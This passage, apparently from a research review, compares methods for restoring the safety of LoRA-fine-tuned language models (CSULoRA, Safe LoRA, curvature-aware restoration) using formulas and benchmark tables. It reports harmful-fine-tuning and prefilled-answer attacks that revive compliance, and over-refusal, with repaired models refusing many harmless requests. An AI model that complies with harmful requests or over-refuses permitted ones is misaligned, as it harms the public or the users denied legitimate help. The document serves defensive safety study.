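*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov et al., 2026) shrinks the suspect parts of an update gradually instead of using a threshold. It keeps only the strongest directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its energy, which avoids the problem with the full-rank formula. Doing this for both the output and input sides of the matrix splits $\Delta W$ into four parts: one within the kept directions on both sides, two within them on only one side, and one outside them on both.

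The method keeps the first part as it is and multiplies each other part $b$ by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}},$$

where $E_b$ is the energy of part $b$ (its squared Frobenius norm), $E_{\text{in}}$ that of the part it keeps and $E_{\text{total}}$ the sum of all four. Finally, it finds the closest update of the original rank and saves this as a new $B$ and $A$.

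Suppose the four energies are 1, 2, 2 and 5. The denominator is 1.5, so the method keeps 43% of each of the two middle parts and 23% of the last. The whole update shrinks to 45% of its original length.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the repair reduced the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 60.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the original model's 2.7%. Training had raised the instruction-following score from 73.6 to 83.0, and the repair lowered it to 79.2, preserving 60% of the gain. On Gemma-3-4B-it, the repair reduced the share of unrefused harmful requests from 48.9% to 1.4% and slightly raised the instruction-following score, from 84.4 to 85.8.

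These are strong results, but the comparison lacks a simple control: multiplying the whole adapter by one constant, which would also shrink it but without using $V$. If harmful compliance requires a large change from the adapter and instruction following benefits from a small one, uniform shrinking might remove most of the harm and keep much of the skill. Only an advantage over this control would show that the directions of $V$ matter.

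### What Safe LoRA costs

A repaired model can also become safer by refusing too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this for Safe LoRA. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They then applied Safe LoRA to the saved adapters and asked the models 240 harmful questions, as well as 500 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. With $\tau = 0.5$, the averages over three task orders for Llama were:

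| Llama-3-8B | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| After Safe LoRA | 20.3% | 43.7% |

Harmful compliance fell by almost half, but refusal of harmless requests roughly quadrupled. Both rates moved about halfway back to those of the original model (55% of the way for harmful compliance and 53% for harmless refusals). This is what one would expect if the method undid about half of the fine-tuning without targeting harmful behaviour specifically.

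The results on Mistral depended on the threshold. At $\tau = 0.5$, average compliance was 72.4%, slightly worse than the 69.6% without repair. For one task order, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried several thresholds. Compliance was 77.5% at $\tau = 0.1$, 72.9% at 0.3, 77.5% at 0.5 and 50.4% at 1.0. A threshold of 1 changes all 128 adapted matrices, and compliance was close to the original model's 52.1%, again as if Safe LoRA had removed most of the adapter. Changing only the ten most suspicious matrices, those with the lowest cosines, did little or nothing, with compliance at 74.7% on Mistral and 36.5% on Llama.

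Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't tune the threshold for each model or measure task performance after the repair, and they trained each later adapter on top of unrepaired ones. The missing task scores matter most, because a method that simply undoes fine-tuning should lower them. When Yi and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2% on school maths and from 88.8% to 75.7% on news classification, but only from 94.8% to 94.0% on film reviews.

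But task scores don't show whether a model refuses harmless requests, so that needs a separate test. In another part of their study, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of safe answers, mostly refusals, into the training data. Mistral's harmful compliance fell to 1.0% and its task scores hardly changed, but it refused 66.4% of the harmless requests, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning. Repairs are usually judged by a low harm rate and a good task score, so the same problem could go unnoticed.

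### Adjusting the adapter with a gradient step

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use the gradient of the loss on harmful text to change the adapter instead of selecting parts of it. They want to raise that loss while letting the loss on the customer's data rise by no more than a small amount. Their update is

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}},$$

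where $\theta$ stands for the adapter's parameters, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful text and $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the customer's data.

Suppose two parameters have the same harm gradient, $\nabla L_{\text{harm}} = (1, 1)$, but the customer's task is ten times as sensitive to the first, so $H_{\text{retain}} = \operatorname{diag}(10, 1)$. The update is $(0.1, 1)$, which raises the harm loss by about 1.1 and the task loss by about 0.55. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harm loss would be $(0.55, 0.55)$, which would raise the task loss by about 1.66, three times as much. This method still changes the first parameter a little, whereas contrastive scoring would leave it out.

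The method takes the adapter, 50 harmful examples for the gradient, and further batches of harmful and customer data for the curvature. The full $H_{\text{retain}}$ would be far too large to store. Bach and colleagues approximate its inverse with L-BFGS, a standard technique that infers curvature from how gradients change over a few small steps, about ten in this case. They multiply the harm gradient by this inverse, scale the result to a fixed length and add it to the adapter. They do this three times, and each round takes about seven minutes on one GPU. (Their printed pseudocode has a minus sign before the inverse, which would lower the harm loss, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the equation.)

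The tests used rank-32 adapters trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the located parameters reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%, while Safe LoRA reduced it to 11.0%. Loss on the fine-tuning task rose from 1.2 to 1.3 with either method. Accuracy on school maths rose from 72.4% to 76.5% with removal and to 75.6% with Safe LoRA. On Llama-2-7B, both methods eliminated harmful answers, and task loss was 1.2 with Safe LoRA and 1.3 with removal. On Qwen2.5-7B, removal reduced harmful answers from 24.7% to 1.5%, and task loss rose from 1.2 to 1.4.

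A gradient of harm can thus guide a good repair, but a good repair doesn't show that the gradient locates the harm, because the update can change every parameter. Looking for the parameters that moved furthest wouldn't help much either. In the example, the second parameter moves ten times as far as the first only because it is easier to change. Bach and colleagues expect the method to work less reliably when safety and the task are entangled, as in creative writing.

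### Comparing results across studies

Five later studies tested Safe LoRA, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing the other methods. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. Results within a row share the same model, training data and test, but results from different studies do not.

| Study | Model | No repair | Safe LoRA | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
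| Yi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 56.6 | 52.1 | 20.4 |
| Ao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Ao and colleagues | Gemma-7B-it | 70.5 | 33.6 | 25.6 |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.6 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-it | 48.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 20.3 | |
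| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral-7B | 69.6 | 72.4 | |

Safe LoRA nearly solved the problem in one row but had no useful effect in two. Its result for Gemma-3-4B-it is the best evidence that it can do more than undo fine-tuning, since instruction following stayed at 85.1, far above the original model's 76.5. The model and the threshold evidently matter at least as much as the method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, using the same hardware and evaluation for all their tests. They found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and safety training, and that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely handle attacks from another.

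In every row that includes a study's own method, that method performs best. These results call for caution, because researchers know their own methods best and often run the others with default settings. For example, Safe Pruning LoRA beat Safe LoRA on all four models in its original paper. But when Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it with default settings, it left harmful compliance at 52.3% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 50.2% on Gemma-3-4B-it, where Safe LoRA achieved 4.0%. No other team has yet run a comparable test of CSULoRA.

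The methods also require different inputs. Safe LoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA and CSULoRA need only the adapter and two public checkpoints. The curvature method needs harmful examples and some of the customer's data, and NLSR needs two safety adapters and harmful prompts with safe answers. A lower harm rate may therefore come from the extra data rather than from a better way of using it.

The papers also define success differently. Ao et al. and Marchenko Breneur et al. count an answer as harmful if it contains no recognisable refusal, so nonsense counts as harmful and a refusal followed by harmful instructions counts as safe. Yi et al. and Bach et al. use models to judge the answer's content.

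### What a successful repair leaves open

A repair may work perfectly even if the removed parameters did not cause the harmful behaviour. Yi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's internal activations. After harmful fine-tuning, the classifiers were still more than 95% accurate. The models had apparently kept the ability to recognise harmful requests and lost only the link between recognition and refusal. Many different changes could restore that link, including changes to parameters that fine-tuning hardly touched.

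A repaired model also doesn't have to resemble the original aligned model internally. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction, the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In the Mistral model trained with safe answers, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original, and the model complied with 1.0% of harmful requests. In another model, trained to match the original model's predictions on the same examples, the similarity was 0.98, but the model complied with 46.7%. Distance from the aligned model is an unreliable sign of harm, at least for these activations, although Safe LoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA rely on a similar idea for weights.

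NLSR's experiment with random entries comes closest to a matched random control for testing localisation, but it copies new values into those entries. Safe Pruning LoRA deletes adapter layers without replacing them, so an easy next step would be to compare it with deleting random adapter layers of similar size.

A repair may also fail when the prompt format changes. Bach and colleagues repeated their test on Llama-3.1-8B with the first four tokens of a compliant answer already in place. The repaired model then gave harmful answers to 63.0% of the prompts, the unrepaired model to 78.4%, and the original model to 47.4%. In the ordinary test, the repaired model had given harmful answers to only 3.0%. Some of the weakness therefore existed before fine-tuning, but the repaired model wouldn't continue so readily from four tokens if it no longer had the harmful behaviour.

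Harmful behaviour can return with further training. Orgad and colleagues restored much of their pruned models' harmful output by training on 30 examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked selected features during long training, misalignment returned by other routes. Wei and colleagues, cited by Yi and colleagues, found that models remain vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks even when the safety-critical neurons that refusal depends on are frozen.

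Even harmless training data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, training Llama on three harmless tasks, one after another, raised its harmful compliance from 5.8% to 33.5%, averaged over all six task orders. A customer who continues training a repaired adapter on ordinary data could therefore undo the repair without meaning to.

Bach and colleagues tested how well repairs survive random changes to the weights. Their method scored 56.1 on a measure of the remaining safety margin, compared with 21.1 for the unrepaired model. But random changes are much gentler than training, which follows a gradient. A more relevant test would fine-tune the repaired model and the original on the same small harmful dataset and count how many examples each needs before it starts to comply with harmful requests. If the repaired model needs far fewer,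 the repair has mostly hidden the behaviour.
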